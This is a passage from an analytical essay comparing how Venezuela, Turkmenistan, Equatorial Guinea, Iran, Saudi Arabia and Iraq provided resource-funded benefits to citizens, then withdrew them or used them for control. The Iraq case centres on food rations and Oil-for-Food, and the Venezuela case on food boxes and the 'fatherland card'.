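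Chávez was facing a recall referendum at the time, and he later said he had launched the missions after polls showed he would lose. He won the vote in August 2004. Voting had worked as it is supposed to, because the threat of losing office made a president with oil money spend it on the poor.

Poverty fell from 49 per cent of Venezuelans in 1999 to 28 per cent in 2010, according to the UN's economic commission for Latin America. Higher wages during the oil boom account for part of this, and poverty also fell in neighbouring countries. The government exaggerated some of the missions' results. It claimed to have taught 1.5 million adults to read and declared the country free of illiteracy in 2005, but the economists Daniel Ortega and Francisco Rodríguez found more than a million illiterate adults in household surveys from the end of that year.

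High prices hid the decline of Venezuela's oil industry. Production fell from nearly 3.5 million barrels a day in 1998 to about 2.7 million in 2013, but the price rose from about $11 a barrel to about $100, so the value of the output increased about sevenfold. PDVSA had lost many of its engineers in the dismissals, and money it needed for wells and refineries went to the missions and other government projects.

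Venezuela's government saved almost none of the revenue from the oil boom. A stabilisation fund set up in 1998 held about $7 billion in 2001, but the government soon withdrew most of it and later stopped paying in. Another fund, Fonden, received more than $100 billion from 2005 onwards and spent it outside the ordinary budget, with little parliamentary oversight. The government also borrowed heavily while oil sold for $100 a barrel, so it had neither savings nor good credit when the price fell in 2014.

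### Hunger and hyperinflation

Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded Chávez in 2013, at first cut imports and kept paying foreign bondholders. Food imports fell by about 70 per cent between 2013 and 2016. Price controls made many goods unprofitable to produce at home, so shops emptied. The central bank covered the government's deficits by creating money, and its own figures show inflation of about 130,000 per cent in 2018.

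Hyperinflation can make a benefit almost worthless without the government announcing a cut. At Venezuela's rate, prices rise about 1,300-fold in a year, and a fixed pension loses more than 99.9 per cent of its value. The government repeatedly raised wages and pensions, but prices rose faster. It also handed out food boxes, which many families came to depend on.

The government stopped publishing many of its statistics, so the best evidence on households comes from ENCOVI, a survey by Venezuelan universities. It classed 48 per cent of households as poor in 2014 and 87 per cent in 2017. In the 2017 survey, nearly two thirds of respondents said they had lost weight in the past year, an average of 11 kilograms. People may not remember their weight accurately, but the survey leaves little doubt that hunger was widespread. By 2021 about 94 per cent of people had incomes below the poverty line.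 The figure was still 73 per cent in 2024, after several years of partial recovery.

Venezuela's economy shrank by about three quarters between 2013 and 2020, one of the largest falls outside a war. UN agencies counted nearly 7.9 million Venezuelan refugees and migrants by the end of 2024, about a quarter of the population. Their departure did little to weaken Maduro, because oil revenue did not depend on them and many were his opponents.

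Voters had tried to change course in December 2015, when they gave the opposition two thirds of the seats in parliament. The Supreme Court, which government allies controlled, then blocked almost everything parliament did, and in 2017 Maduro set up a rival assembly. Chávez had started the missions because he could lose an election, but by the time people most needed the power to vote out their government, Maduro had taken most of it away.

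### Policy or sanctions

In August 2017, the United States barred Venezuela's government and PDVSA from most new borrowing in American markets, and in January 2019 it banned most oil trade with PDVSA. Economists disagree about how much of the collapse these sanctions caused.

Mark Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs argued in 2019 that the sanctions of August 2017 had caused tens of thousands of deaths. They pointed out that oil output in Venezuela and neighbouring Colombia had been falling at similar rates, until Venezuela's suddenly fell much faster. Ricardo Hausmann and Frank Muci replied that Colombia was a poor comparison, because its industry did not have Venezuela's debts, mismanagement and loss of staff. Other critics showed that food imports, health and incomes had all deteriorated badly before those sanctions.

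The timing partly supports both sides. The central bank's figures show that the economy had shrunk to about 75% of its 2013 size by the end of 2016, before either set of sanctions. It was at about 63% a year later and about 25% in 2020. The government had therefore caused a depression before the sanctions began, and most of the hunger in the early surveys also came before them. But two thirds of the fall in output came after 2016, when sanctions, failing oil wells, hyperinflation and, in 2020, the pandemic were all damaging the economy.

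Francisco Rodríguez, the economist who had questioned the literacy figures, later found that after 2017, output fell faster in Venezuelan oil ventures that had relied on foreign finance than in those that had not. This is better evidence than the comparison with Colombia because all the ventures operated under the same government. It suggests that sanctions probably cut oil output substantially, but it doesn't show how many people would have gone hungry without the sanctions.

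### Who controls the oil money in 2026

American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The Trump administration then took control of Venezuela's oil sales. Buyers paid into accounts under American control, the first of them in Qatar, and an executive order of 9 January protected the money from Venezuela's creditors. The first sales brought in about $500 million, of which $300 million went to Venezuelan banks to sell to businesses that needed dollars. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told senators that Venezuelan officials would submit monthly budgets for American approval.

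This arrangement could prevent some of the old abuses, since officials in Caracas could no longer spend the money in secret. But it made Venezuelans dependent on a foreign government they could not vote out, much as Nauruans depend on Australia, although the oil belongs to Venezuela.

The arrangement gave households no share of their own. At the start of 2026 Venezuela's minimum wage was still 130 bolívars a month, where the government had set it in March 2022, and was worth less than 50 US cents. State employees lived mainly on bonuses of about $160 a month, and pensioners received much less. The bonuses do not count towards pensions or severance pay, and the government can change them by decree.

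### What failed first, and what people fell back on

| | Nauru | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| First to fail | The trust, years before wages stopped | Oil output and savings, during the boom |
| First large loss for citizens | Public wages | Imported food and medicine |
| Protected longest | Public jobs, though unpaid; politicians' privileges | Foreign bondholders until 2017; almost free petrol until 2020 |
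| Other income | Very little | Private trade, and money from relatives abroad |

In both countries, the savings were gone before most people noticed any loss. The governments then kept the benefits that were most visible or useful to them for as long as they could. Nauru's government employees kept their jobs but went unpaid. Venezuelans could fill a car for almost nothing, when they could find petrol, while hospitals ran out of medicine. Maduro also gave army officers, who were best able to remove him, control of PDVSA and much of the food trade, so they had a reason to keep him in power.

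Venezuelans had more ways than Nauruans to earn a living outside the state. After the government relaxed its price and currency controls in 2019, shops began trading openly in dollars, and emigrants sent money home. Nauruans had hardly any private employers and no land border to cross. They could move to Australia only if they met its ordinary immigration rules.

Nauru's small population made it cheap to rescue. Australian aid of A$27.4 million in 2007–08 came to about A$2,700 per resident. Aid at the same rate for Venezuela's roughly 28 million people would have cost more than A$70 billion a year.

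## How provision changed when rulers' priorities did: Turkmenistan, Equatorial Guinea, Iran and Saudi Arabia

Nauru and Venezuela stopped providing for their citizens because they ran out of money. Rulers can also stop because they would rather spend the money on something else, and large savings do not protect citizens against that. The two causes often occur together, since a ruler who is short of money has to choose what to keep. The causes are easiest to tell apart when revenue is rising, as it was during Equatorial Guinea's oil boom and when Saudi Arabia demolished large parts of Jeddah. In Turkmenistan and Iran revenue fell, so the best evidence is what each government kept paying for and whether it restored the benefits it had cut when sales recovered.

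### Free gas in Turkmenistan

Turkmenistan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, has the world's fourth-largest reserves of natural gas. In 1993 its first president, Saparmurat Niyazov, gave households free gas, electricity, water and salt. The Times of Central Asia describes this as an unspoken deal in which people submitted to a police state in return. According to UNHCR's *Turkmenistan Eliminates Generous Energy and Utilities Subsidies for Citizens*, Niyazov first promised the free supply for ten years and then extended the promise to 2030.

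His successor, Gurbanguly Berdymukhamedov, kept the benefit but capped it. DW's *Turkmen leader wants to end free power and gas* (2017) lists each person's free allowance as 35 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 50 cubic metres of gas a month, and 250 litres of water a day. The caps probably did little to limit use at first, because households got their first electricity and gas meters only in 2018, according to RFE/RL's *Grim Choice*.

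In October 2017 Berdymukhamedov told a council of elders that people would gradually start paying. bne IntelliNews' *Crisis-hit Turkmenistan entirely scraps free gas, water and power* (2018) reports that the government reduced the allowances before he abolished them by decree in September 2018. The first bills came in 2019, at what the government called preferential prices.

The promise to continue until 2030 did not legally bind the president. In his resolution, as published by the Government of Turkmenistan, he declared that the 1992 decisions creating the benefit were outdated. According to the state news agency TDH, the official reason was to develop free market relations and "rationalize" the cost of utilities.

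Falling revenue was certainly part of the real reason. Rappler reported that energy prices had dropped since 2014 and that Russia had stopped buying Turkmen gas, which left China as the main customer. But the free gas was cheap compared with what the government spent on prestige. Each person's full allowance was 600 cubic metres a year, worth $120 at about $200 per thousand cubic metres, roughly what China was paying. For 6 million people, that came to some $700 million a year. Even this overstates what the government gave up, because it had few other buyers for the gas.

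In 2016 Turkmenistan opened a falcon-shaped airport in the capital, Ashgabat, that cost a reported $2.3 billion. A sports complex for the Asian Indoor and Martial Arts Games cost about $5 billion, and the Games ended less than a month before Berdymukhamedov spoke to the elders. Together the two projects cost as much as ten years of free gas. The government had committed itself to much of this spending before revenue fell, so its later choices are better evidence of its priorities. After Russia resumed some gas purchases in 2019, the government did not bring back free utilities, but by 2023 it had built a new city, Arkadag, named after Berdymukhamedov's honorific title, for a reported $3 billion or more.

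During the pandemic, officials in the eastern region of Lebap threatened to cut off food supplies to households that were behind on the new bills. RFE/RL knew of at least ten families there who could not pay before the deadline.

### Equatorial Guinea's oil boom

Equatorial Guinea is the clearest case of a state collecting resource rents without providing for its people, because its revenue was rising. Before companies found oil in 1991, the country's total income was $132 million a year, or $330 a head, according to Polity's *How Health and Education Pay the Price for Self-Dealing in Equatorial Guinea*. Human Rights Watch (2013) reports that GDP grew more than fivefold, from $2.8 billion in 2003 to $15.1 billion in 2008. It also quotes the World Bank's finding that oil had had "no impact on the country's dismal social indicators".

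The budget helps explain why. Human Rights Watch's *Equatorial Guinea* (2017) found that the government spent 2 to 3 per cent of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011, compared with about 80 per cent on infrastructure. The government could have doubled its health and education spending by moving less than a twentieth of the infrastructure money.

Children's health and schooling in Equatorial Guinea were correspondingly poor. The UN estimated child mortality in 2015 at roughly 90 per thousand births, about ten times Oman's rate. Saadoun, a Human Rights Watch researcher, wrote that more than half of primary-age children were not in school and that more than half of children under four lacked adequate food.

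Roads and power stations are also provision, and a country with few doctors and teachers cannot quickly spend billions on hospitals and schools. These points partly defend the government's spending, but Oman had only three modern schools in 1970 and built a national system within a generation. Much of Equatorial Guinea's infrastructure was also of little use to most people. The state had already paid for government buildings in its two main cities when it began building a new capital, Oyala, in the jungle. According to Globalnyt, a Danish news site, the IMF put planned spending on Oyala at $8 billion in 2015, or more than $6,000 per inhabitant of the country. The project would take half of all public investment in 2016, according to a draft IMF report, at a time when oil income was already falling.

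Human Rights Watch's *"Manna From Heaven"?* (2017) blames self-dealing for the choice of projects. An official who owns part of a construction company profits from a large building contract but gains much less from nurses' salaries. Selectorate theory predicts that a ruler with a small coalition will spend this way.

Foreign courts did act against one member of the ruling family. In 2017 a French court tried the president's son, Vice-President Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, in his absence and convicted him of laundering more than $120 million. He denied wrongdoing. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2021, making final the confiscation of assets including a mansion in Paris. In the United States, he had settled a civil case in 2014 by agreeing to give up a house in Malibu and other property, without admitting wrongdoing. The American authorities later put $26.6 million from that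 settlement towards vaccines and medical supplies for Equatorial Guinea, or less than $20 per inhabitant. Citizens had no domestic court that could have ordered their government to fund the vaccines.

### Cash for cheap energy in Iran

Iran's government kept energy so cheap that in 2010 diesel cost less than two US cents a litre. *Universal Basic Income by Default* (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019) cites official estimates that low prices cost the state more than $100 billion a year and that 70 per cent of the benefit went to the richest 30 per cent of people. On 19 December 2010, the government raised most energy prices several times over and doubled the price of bread. In return, it paid nearly every Iranian 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. An average-sized household received about two thirds of the minimum wage.

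President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad wanted to redistribute income, and replacing cheap fuel with cash seemed the most effective way. Lack of money was not the main reason for the reform. Salehi-Isfahani (2014), in *Iran's subsidy reform from promise to disappointment*, points out that serious discussion began around 2007, when oil revenue was at its height. Ahmadinejad had planned to exclude the richest 30 per cent, but so many households objected to their classification that he paid everyone the same.

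Iranians doubted that the government would compensate them once prices had gone up, so it put the money in their bank accounts weeks beforehand and unlocked it on the day of the increase. The reform went through without the riots that often follow much smaller price rises elsewhere.

Poverty fell sharply. Using a line of $5 a day, adjusted for local prices, Salehi-Isfahani found these rates:

| Iranian year beginning in March | Rural poverty | Poverty nationwide |
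|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13.4% | 10.2% |
| 2010 | 10.3% | 7.8% |
| 2011 | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 2012 | 5.0% | 5.1% |

Nearly half of the national fall came in the 2010 survey year, when households received the cash only in the last three months, so other causes may have contributed. But the economy stagnated over the whole period, and spending per person still rose by 30 per cent near the bottom of the distribution while falling by 7 per cent near the top. That pattern would be hard to explain without the cash.

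Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri (2019), in *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran*, estimated a larger effect. Using a different poverty line, they calculated that 12 per cent of Iranians were poor in 2011–12 and about 22 per cent would have been without the payment. Their comparison assumes that energy prices would have risen anyway, so it measures how much the poor needed the cash after the reform, which is more than they gained from exchanging cheap energy for cash.

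### A cut that nobody announced

The payment stayed at 455,000 rials for more than a decade. If prices rise by a fraction π each year, a fixed sum P is worth this much after t years, in the prices of the first year:

real value = P / (1 + π)^t

At 10 per cent inflation, the fixed payment loses half its value in about seven years, and at 40 per cent in about two. Karshenas and Tabatabai calculate that the payment bought 47 per cent of its 2010 value by 2013 and 30 per cent by 2017. *The Wrecking Force of Inflation* (Enami and Lustig, 2018) found that the payment's effect on poverty shrank by about 40 per cent in five years.

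The fall was even steeper in dollars, because the rial lost value faster than prices rose. The table's figures come from Karshenas and Tabatabai, Sinaiee (2025), *As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts*, and the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune.

| Date | Monthly cash per person | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | 455,000 rials | $45 |
| August 2013 | 455,000 rials | $15 |
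| End of 2018 | 455,000 rials | Under $5 |
| May 2022, old rate | 455,000 rials | $1.50 |
| May 2022, new rate | 3–4 million rials | $11–14 |
| April 2025 | 3–4 million rials | About $4–5 |

Ahmadinejad's government caused some of the inflation. Parliament had limited how much money the reform could raise in its first year, and Karshenas and Tabatabai estimate that a payment within the spirit of the law would have been about $17 a month. Ahmadinejad set it at $45. This was more than the higher prices brought in, so his government printed money to cover the gap. Sanctions then halved oil exports in 2012, and the rial collapsed.

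President Hassan Rouhani left the payment unchanged even after most sanctions ended in January 2016 and oil exports rose quickly, so falling revenue does not explain why it stayed frozen. Karshenas and Tabatabai conclude that his government was letting the programme "bleed to death gradually". They report that the government saw it as an inherited burden, and that many officials and economists would have preferred to spend the money on health, education and infrastructure.

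Iranians successfully resisted more open cuts. In 2016 parliament passed a law that would have excluded about 24 million people, but the government removed only 5 million and had to reinstate 1.5 million of them after complaints. It planned to exclude millions more in 2018, but quietly dropped the plan after unrest in about a hundred cities. People removed from the list knew whom to complain to. Inflation took more from everybody than exclusion would have taken from most of those affected, but it did so a little each month, and people could blame shopkeepers, sanctions or the central bank.

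President Masoud Pezeshkian's government returned to excluding people in 2025, with a plan to remove about 18 million better-off recipients from the cash payments. By early 2026, over 70 million people were receiving cash and roughly 16 million were not, according to Financial Tribune.

In January 2026, during mass protests over prices, the government again replaced a subsidy with direct payments, as Ahmadinejad had done. It stopped selling cheap dollars to importers of most basic goods and gave people a monthly food credit instead. NIAC's *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates Amid Inflation, Protests* describes an initial deposit of four months' credit, while the cash payments continued. The credit was 10 million rials a month each for about 80 million people, an amount Fortune (2026) valued at $7 per person. At that exchange rate it would cost about $6.7 billion a year, compared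 with the $10 billion a year the government had been spending on the import subsidy, and its dollar cost would fall further whenever the rial lost value.

The credit did not quiet the protests, and security forces crushed them in what Arab News' *Iran’s currency drops to record low against dollar, tracking websites say* called the bloodiest crackdown since the 1979 revolution. Four credits covered 28 per cent of a basic food basket for a family of four, which Financial Tribune put at 142.6 million rials a month. War with the United States began in late February. By May a dollar cost 1.8 million rials (Fortune, 2026), so the credit was worth about $5.60.

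It is unclear whether the government has since raised the credit. In October, *Iran Regime's Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion* (Miller, 2026), published on a website hostile to the government, reported that a promised increase was late and that 15 million people might lose the credit. Nine days later, Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026) reported that Iran was preparing larger coupons under an American blockade. With its ports blocked, Iran may be unable to afford more, so the changes of 2026 are weaker evidence of its rulers' priorities than the years of recovery after 2016.

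### Evictions in Jeddah and for Neom

Saudi Arabia's government began demolishing homes in Jeddah in October 2021 as part of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's plan to remake the economy. It was collecting more oil money and a higher value-added tax at the time, and the next year it had its first budget surplus in almost a decade. In *Saudi Arabia* (2022), Amnesty International counted more than 558,000 affected residents in over 60 neighbourhoods. They had between one day and six weeks to leave, although officials had finished the plans almost three years earlier.

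The government announced compensation on 31 January 2022, nearly four months after the first demolitions. According to Dawn (2022), the package included free housing for Saudis from the cleared districts. It excluded foreigners, who made up 47 per cent of those evicted, or about 260,000 people. Officials valued properties only after demolishing them, which left owners little evidence to dispute the valuation.

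Even this compensation may have come only because people protested. An analyst told NPR (2022) that the demolitions caused the first mass online outcry she had seen in Saudi Arabia over such an issue, and that the offer came afterwards. Criticising the government was dangerous, so people must have been very angry. They got money and housing but still lost their homes.

The Saudi government sought to evict members of the Huwaitat tribe from land it wanted for Neom, a planned $500 billion development in the north-west. In 2020 security forces killed Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had refused to leave, in a raid on his home. Middle East Eye's *Neom* reports that the authorities arrested or detained at least 47 members of the tribe for resisting eviction. Courts sentenced some to long prison terms and others to death, according to ALQST (2023), a Saudi human rights group.

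ALQST's *Last inhabitants of Al-Khuraiba village evicted to make way for Neom* found that many of the displaced never received the compensation officials had promised. The authorities also refused requests to resettle people nearby, and many had to move far away, often to poorer areas. ALQST campaigns against the Saudi government, and outsiders cannot easily check its account of who was paid. But the government's treatment of those who objected would have discouraged anyone else from disputing an offer.

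The Huwaitat were citizens with the same claim to free schools and hospitals as other Saudis, but this did not give them a right to stay where they lived. When the ruler's plans changed again, they could not recover what they had lost. By 2024 Neom's planners had reportedly cut the number of people they expected in the linear city by 2030 from 1.5 million to fewer than 300,000.

### Four forms of withdrawal

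Rulers in these countries withdrew provision, or withheld it, in four ways.

| Form | Main example | What people notice | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Turkmenistan's free utilities | A decree and a first bill | A law the ruler cannot cancel alone |
| Erosion by inflation | Iran's monthly payment | Rising prices | Automatic increases in line with prices |
| Neglect | Equatorial Guinea's clinics and schools | Little, if services were always poor | Published budgets, and power to punish officials |
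| Displacement | Jeddah and Neom | Demolition crews | A court that can stop the work beforehand |

These forms can follow one another. Iran replaced cheap energy with cash payments, which inflation then eroded. Inflation also made energy cheap again, because the government left its price fixed for more than three years. Salehi-Isfahani found that energy prices fell by over 60 per cent in real terms. But the better-off gain most from cheap energy, so its return did not make up for what poor households lost as the cash payments lost value. Kuwait's revocations of citizenship work like a repeal that applies only to selected people.

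When a government repeals a benefit or displaces people, the date is known and it is obvious who is responsible. Iranians repeatedly stopped their government from removing people from the payment list, and evicted Saudis in Jeddah obtained compensation. Erosion and neglect met much less organised resistance, although erosion removed most of the value of a payment to more than 70 million people and neglect probably led to the deaths of many children in Equatorial Guinea. A ruler who wants to spend the money elsewhere therefore has good reason to leave a benefit in place and stop paying to maintain it.

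## Food rations as provision and control in Iraq and Venezuela

The United Nations stopped Iraq's oil exports in August 1990, just after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq imported about 70 per cent of its food and paid for it with oil, so the embargo threatened most of the population with hunger. Within weeks Saddam Hussein's government introduced a new benefit, selling every household a monthly basket of food for almost nothing. The ration helped Iraqis survive nearly thirteen years of sanctions, and it gave the government a list of everyone who depended on it for food. Venezuela's government set up a less reliable system of food boxes in 2016.

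### How the Iraqi ration worked

Iraq's government gave each household a ration card with coupons for flour, rice, sugar, cooking oil, tea and baby milk. Every month the family took the card to a local agent, usually a grocer, and handed over one coupon for each item. The agent exchanged the coupons for food from government warehouses, sold it at the official price and kept a tenth of the takings. *Household Food Security in Iraq*, a UNICEF note from about 2002, dates the first rations to September 1990.

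The economists Jean Drèze and Haris Gazdar examined the system a year later, travelling freely around government-held Iraq with an interpreter they had chosen themselves. *Hunger and Poverty in Iraq, 1991* (1992) describes why cheating was difficult. The 48,023 agents could get no food without coupons, which customers gave up only if they were satisfied. Everyone was entitled to the same quantities at the same prices, so families knew what they were owed.

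They looked for people the system had left out, in remote villages, poor districts, minority communities and places known for hostility to the government. They found no household without a card, and nobody who knew of one. Of the 41 households that could say how much flour they received, 36 got exactly the official 8 kilograms per person. Apart from the months of war and uprising in early 1991, only one of 58 households had ever missed a delivery. The sample was small, but if the government had been excluding whole communities, they would probably have found some.

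The monthly ration for a family of six with a baby cost 11 dinars, compared with 219 dinars in the market. The family saved 208 dinars, more than a soldier or an unskilled labourer earned in a month. But the ration supplied only about 1,400 calories per person a day, a little less than half of what Iraqis had eaten before the crisis. Buying the rest of their old diet would have cost the family another 800 dinars, and few jobs paid more than 250. Many families were selling their furniture and jewellery to buy food.

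### Oil-for-Food

In August 1991 the Security Council offered to let Iraq sell up to $1.6 billion of oil over six months and spend part of the money on food and medicine under UN supervision. Saddam Hussein's government would not accept the supervision. Drèze and Gazdar thought the unpopular government was very unlikely to cut a programme as popular as the food ration unless it ran out of resources. In September 1994 the government cut the ration by an average of 40 per cent, according to MERIP's *Intervention Sovereignty and Responsibility* (1995). It agreed to a larger UN scheme, Oil-for-Food, in May 1996, and the first food arrived in March 1997.

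Under Oil-for-Food, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN-controlled account, and the money bought goods that the UN had approved. The Iraqi government distributed the food in the centre and south through its existing agents, and UN agencies distributed it in the Kurdish north. The table shows what the ration supplied in the centre and south, using figures from Drèze and Gazdar, the UNICEF note and a report by the UN's two main food agencies, FAO and WFP, which visited Iraq in May 2000.

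| Period | Ration, calories per person a day |
|---|---|
| War of early 1991 | About 1,000, where it arrived |
| August 1991 | 1,400 |
| 1996 | 1,295 |
| First half of 1997 | 1,565 |
| Mid-1998 to late 1999 | About 2,000 |
| About 2002 | 2,230 |

*Observations on the Oil for Food Program and Iraq's Food Security* (2004), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, presents a similar rise, from 1,300 to 2,300 calories, as growth in average food intake. But these figures match the ration alone. Iraqis also bought food, and in 2000 the UN agencies put their total intake at around 2,500 calories.

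By then the main problem was that the ration contained no vegetables, fruit or meat, which many families could not afford to buy. The UN agencies found that more than half of adults were overweight, while about 10 per cent of children under five were dangerously thin. They also concluded that the rationing system had prevented famine. Human Rights Watch (2000) similarly credited Oil-for-Food with helping to prevent the famine that had threatened in 1995, and thought that food aid had been fairly straightforward because the UN could use an existing system.

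Estimates of how many people depended on the ration vary with the definition of dependence. A World Food Programme survey before the 2003 invasion found that 60 per cent of people in the centre and south relied on food aid, according to Dawn's *Iraqis now solely rely on food aid*. In September 2003, UN agencies estimated that about 80 per cent of Iraqis would become vulnerable to hunger without the ration. A year later, another World Food Programme survey classed a quarter of the population as highly dependent on rations and a further 14 per cent as at risk of hunger if they stopped, according to Scoop's *One Quarter Of Iraqis Still Depend On Food Rations*.

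According to the UNICEF note, the ration made up 83 per cent of a schoolteacher's income. A month's food cost the state $24.50 per person, and the teacher's monthly salary was about $5, so losing the ration would have reduced the teacher's income far more than losing the job.

### What happened to Iraq's children

The best-known figure about sanctions on Iraq, half a million dead children, is wrong. It came from a survey that UNICEF carried out in 1999, jointly in the centre and south with the Iraqi government, which supplied the interviewers there. They recorded 59 deaths of children under five per thousand births in 1990, 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998. UNICEF's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer deaths between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Opponents of the sanctions cited the survey, and Tony Blair used its results in 2010 to defend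 the invasion of Iraq.

Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared the 1999 results with three large surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011. All three asked women for full birth histories and put child mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per thousand, and none showed a large and lasting rise after 1990. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when staff entered the answers.

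Mothers sometimes leave out children who died, which would make the later figures too low. The 2004 survey's organisers suspected this and sent interviewers back to every household, but the answers were still surprisingly low. Under-reporting would also have to be far worse after 2003 than in 1999 to explain the gap. A smaller 1995 survey in Baghdad, which also used government field staff, had led to an estimate of 567,000 deaths. When researchers returned to the same women with outside supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths.

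The Volcker Committee, which investigated Oil-for-Food for the UN, published an expert study in 2005 that estimated up to 68,000 additional child deaths between 1991 and 1995. The experts had little consistent data and assumed a much higher normal death rate than the later surveys found, so this figure is uncertain too.

Sanctions still caused severe hardship. Boone, Gazdar and Hussain (1997), in *Sanctions Against Iraq*, found that real earnings fell by about 90 per cent in the first year and by about another 40 per cent by 1996, which would leave a worker with about 6 per cent of the original wage. The Volcker Committee's experts found that the share of young children with stunted growth rose from about 18 per cent in 1991 to more than 30 per cent in 1996, then fell to about 22 per cent by 1999. Iraqi officials helped collect much of the nutrition data, so the exact figures should be treated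 with some caution. But the fall in wages and the 1994 ration cut are enough to show that people were poor and hungry. Dyson and Cetorelli think the ration is probably one reason more children did not die.

### Losing the card

The government also learned from the ration lists where every family lived and how many people were in it. According to the UNICEF note, the agents may have had links to some 20,000 local councils that also handled security and kept "tight control over the population". Experts quoted in Herald-Standard's *Iraq's ration system will be tested in war* said the system had strengthened Saddam Hussein just when defeat and sanctions had made him most vulnerable. The Volcker Committee's experts agreed that central distribution had given the government more control, but they relied on what was "widely reported" and did not measure the effect.

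Officials could cut off a household. Drèze and Gazdar were told that anyone who tried to get a second card was excluded from the system at once. The penalty was for fraud, but it would have worked equally well against disloyalty.

Records of the ruling Ba'ath Party, taken out of Iraq after the invasion, show that the party did treat other benefits this way. According to the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein's Ba'th Party*, the historian Joseph Sassoon found that jobs, bonuses and pensions depended on party awards, and that people relied on these rewards more as sanctions took effect. Stanford News (2018) reports that the political scientist Lisa Blaydes found in the same records that the party often punished the families of people who failed to support it. Faust's *The Ba'thification of Iraq* (2012) argues that benefits were as important to the regime's control as violence and surveillance.

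There is less evidence about ration cards. Exiles and human rights investigators reported that families of army deserters lost their cards, and that officials confiscated the cards of Kurds and others they expelled from the oil-rich area around Kirkuk. These reports are plausible, but they do not show how often this happened. One man Drèze and Gazdar interviewed praised the ration but eloquently criticised Saddam Hussein, so in 1991 at least, an outspoken critic could still collect rations. The government may have withdrawn few cards because the threat of losing them was usually enough to make people comply.

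In the Kurdish north, the government could not single out families for punishment. Kurdish rebels had taken control of much of the region in 1991, and the ration system did not operate there. That October, Baghdad withdrew its officials, stopped paying public employees and restricted the food and fuel that could enter. Kurds then lived under Baghdad's embargo as well as the UN embargo on Iraq. This fits a wider pattern in Blaydes's work, which Musings on Iraq's *Review Lisa Blaydes, State Of Repression, Iraq Under Saddam Hussein* (2025) summarises. The state punished whole communities when it did not know them well enough to choose whom to punish.

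Baghdad's blockade of the north became much less effective when the UN began feeding people there. By January 2000, Oil-for-Food had made $710 per person available in the north, compared with $455 in the centre and south, according to Human Rights Watch. Child nutrition improved more in the north, partly because of this extra money.

### How a benefit becomes leverage

A family that depends on a ration has to consider what it would lose by refusing a demand from whoever supplies it. Suppose the ration is worth V a month, the family could replace A of that from other sources, and refusing carries a probability p of losing the card. If complying with the demand costs the family c a month, it will comply when

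p × (V − A) > c

In 1991 the ration saved an Iraqi family of six 208 dinars a month. If nobody else could supply food and refusing a demand carried a 10 per cent chance of losing the ration card, the family would accept any demand, such as sending a son to party meetings, that cost it less than about 21 dinars a month. If a charity could replace half the ration, the limit would fall to about 10 dinars.

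Widespread poverty makes V large for most of the population, so the government can use the same threat against almost anyone. A monopoly on supply keeps A small. A list of names raises p, because officials can punish a family that refuses without punishing its neighbours. A subsidy on bread in every shop may be just as generous, but a government can't easily withdraw it from one household.

The government also has to know who refused. It can see who joined the party or deserted from the army, but if ballots are secret it cannot see how someone voted. Then p should be close to zero for the choice of candidate, unless voters believe that officials can find out.

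### Venezuela's food boxes

Nicolás Maduro's government began distributing subsidised food boxes in 2016, after economic collapse had emptied Venezuela's shops. Local Supply and Production Committees (CLAP, from the Spanish initials) listed the households in each neighbourhood and sold them boxes of rice, pasta, flour, oil and other staples at a token price. The committees were designed to include activists from the ruling party. Unlike the grocers who handed out rations in Iraq, the people who delivered the boxes were often neighbours whose political work included getting people to vote.

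The government said that the boxes reached about 6 million households. The university survey ENCOVI found in 2019–20 that roughly nine in ten households received them, so coverage was nearly as broad as Iraq's. But the boxes often came late or with items missing, and they lasted most families much less than a month. Venezuelans could also buy food if they had dollars, which many received from relatives abroad, so the government had much more leverage over people without dollars.

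In January 2017 the Venezuelan government added a second list, a database of benefits linked to a new identity card called the "fatherland card". Officials could scan a code on the card. The government paid cash bonuses through it, and in many neighbourhoods people needed it to get a food box. By late 2018 about 18 million people, more than half the population, had a card, according to official figures. Reuters reported that year that the Chinese company ZTE had helped build the database, which could record whether someone had voted.

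The pressure was most visible at the presidential election of May 2018. Maduro suggested before the vote that people who voted with their fatherland card might receive a prize. On election day, party workers set up "red points", tents near polling stations where they scanned the cards of people who had voted. The main challenger, Henri Falcón, complained of almost 13,000 red points. In 2019 the UN human rights office concluded that the authorities were discriminating politically in distributing social benefits and using the benefits for social control. People it interviewed said that local committees had left them off the food lists because they did not support the government.

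This is good evidence that officials tried to use food to influence voters. It is much weaker evidence of how many votes they gained:

- Scanning a card outside a polling station shows that its holder turned up, but not how he or she voted.
- Government supporters were probably keener to register, so a link between having the card and voting for Maduro would not prove that anyone was afraid.
- Interviews can show that committees excluded some people for their politics, but not how common this was.
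- Official turnout in 2018 was only 46 per cent, although the opposition's call for a boycott also reduced it.

The July 2024 election is the best test, because the opposition collected tally sheets from more than 80 per cent of the voting machines. These showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about two thirds of the vote. Maduro's government still ran the food boxes and the card, so millions of people who depended on them must have voted against him. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, and security forces arrested some 2,000 people in the protests that followed. The boxes may have helped Maduro get people to the polls, but he needed officials and police to stay in power after the vote.

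### The Iraqi ration after 2003

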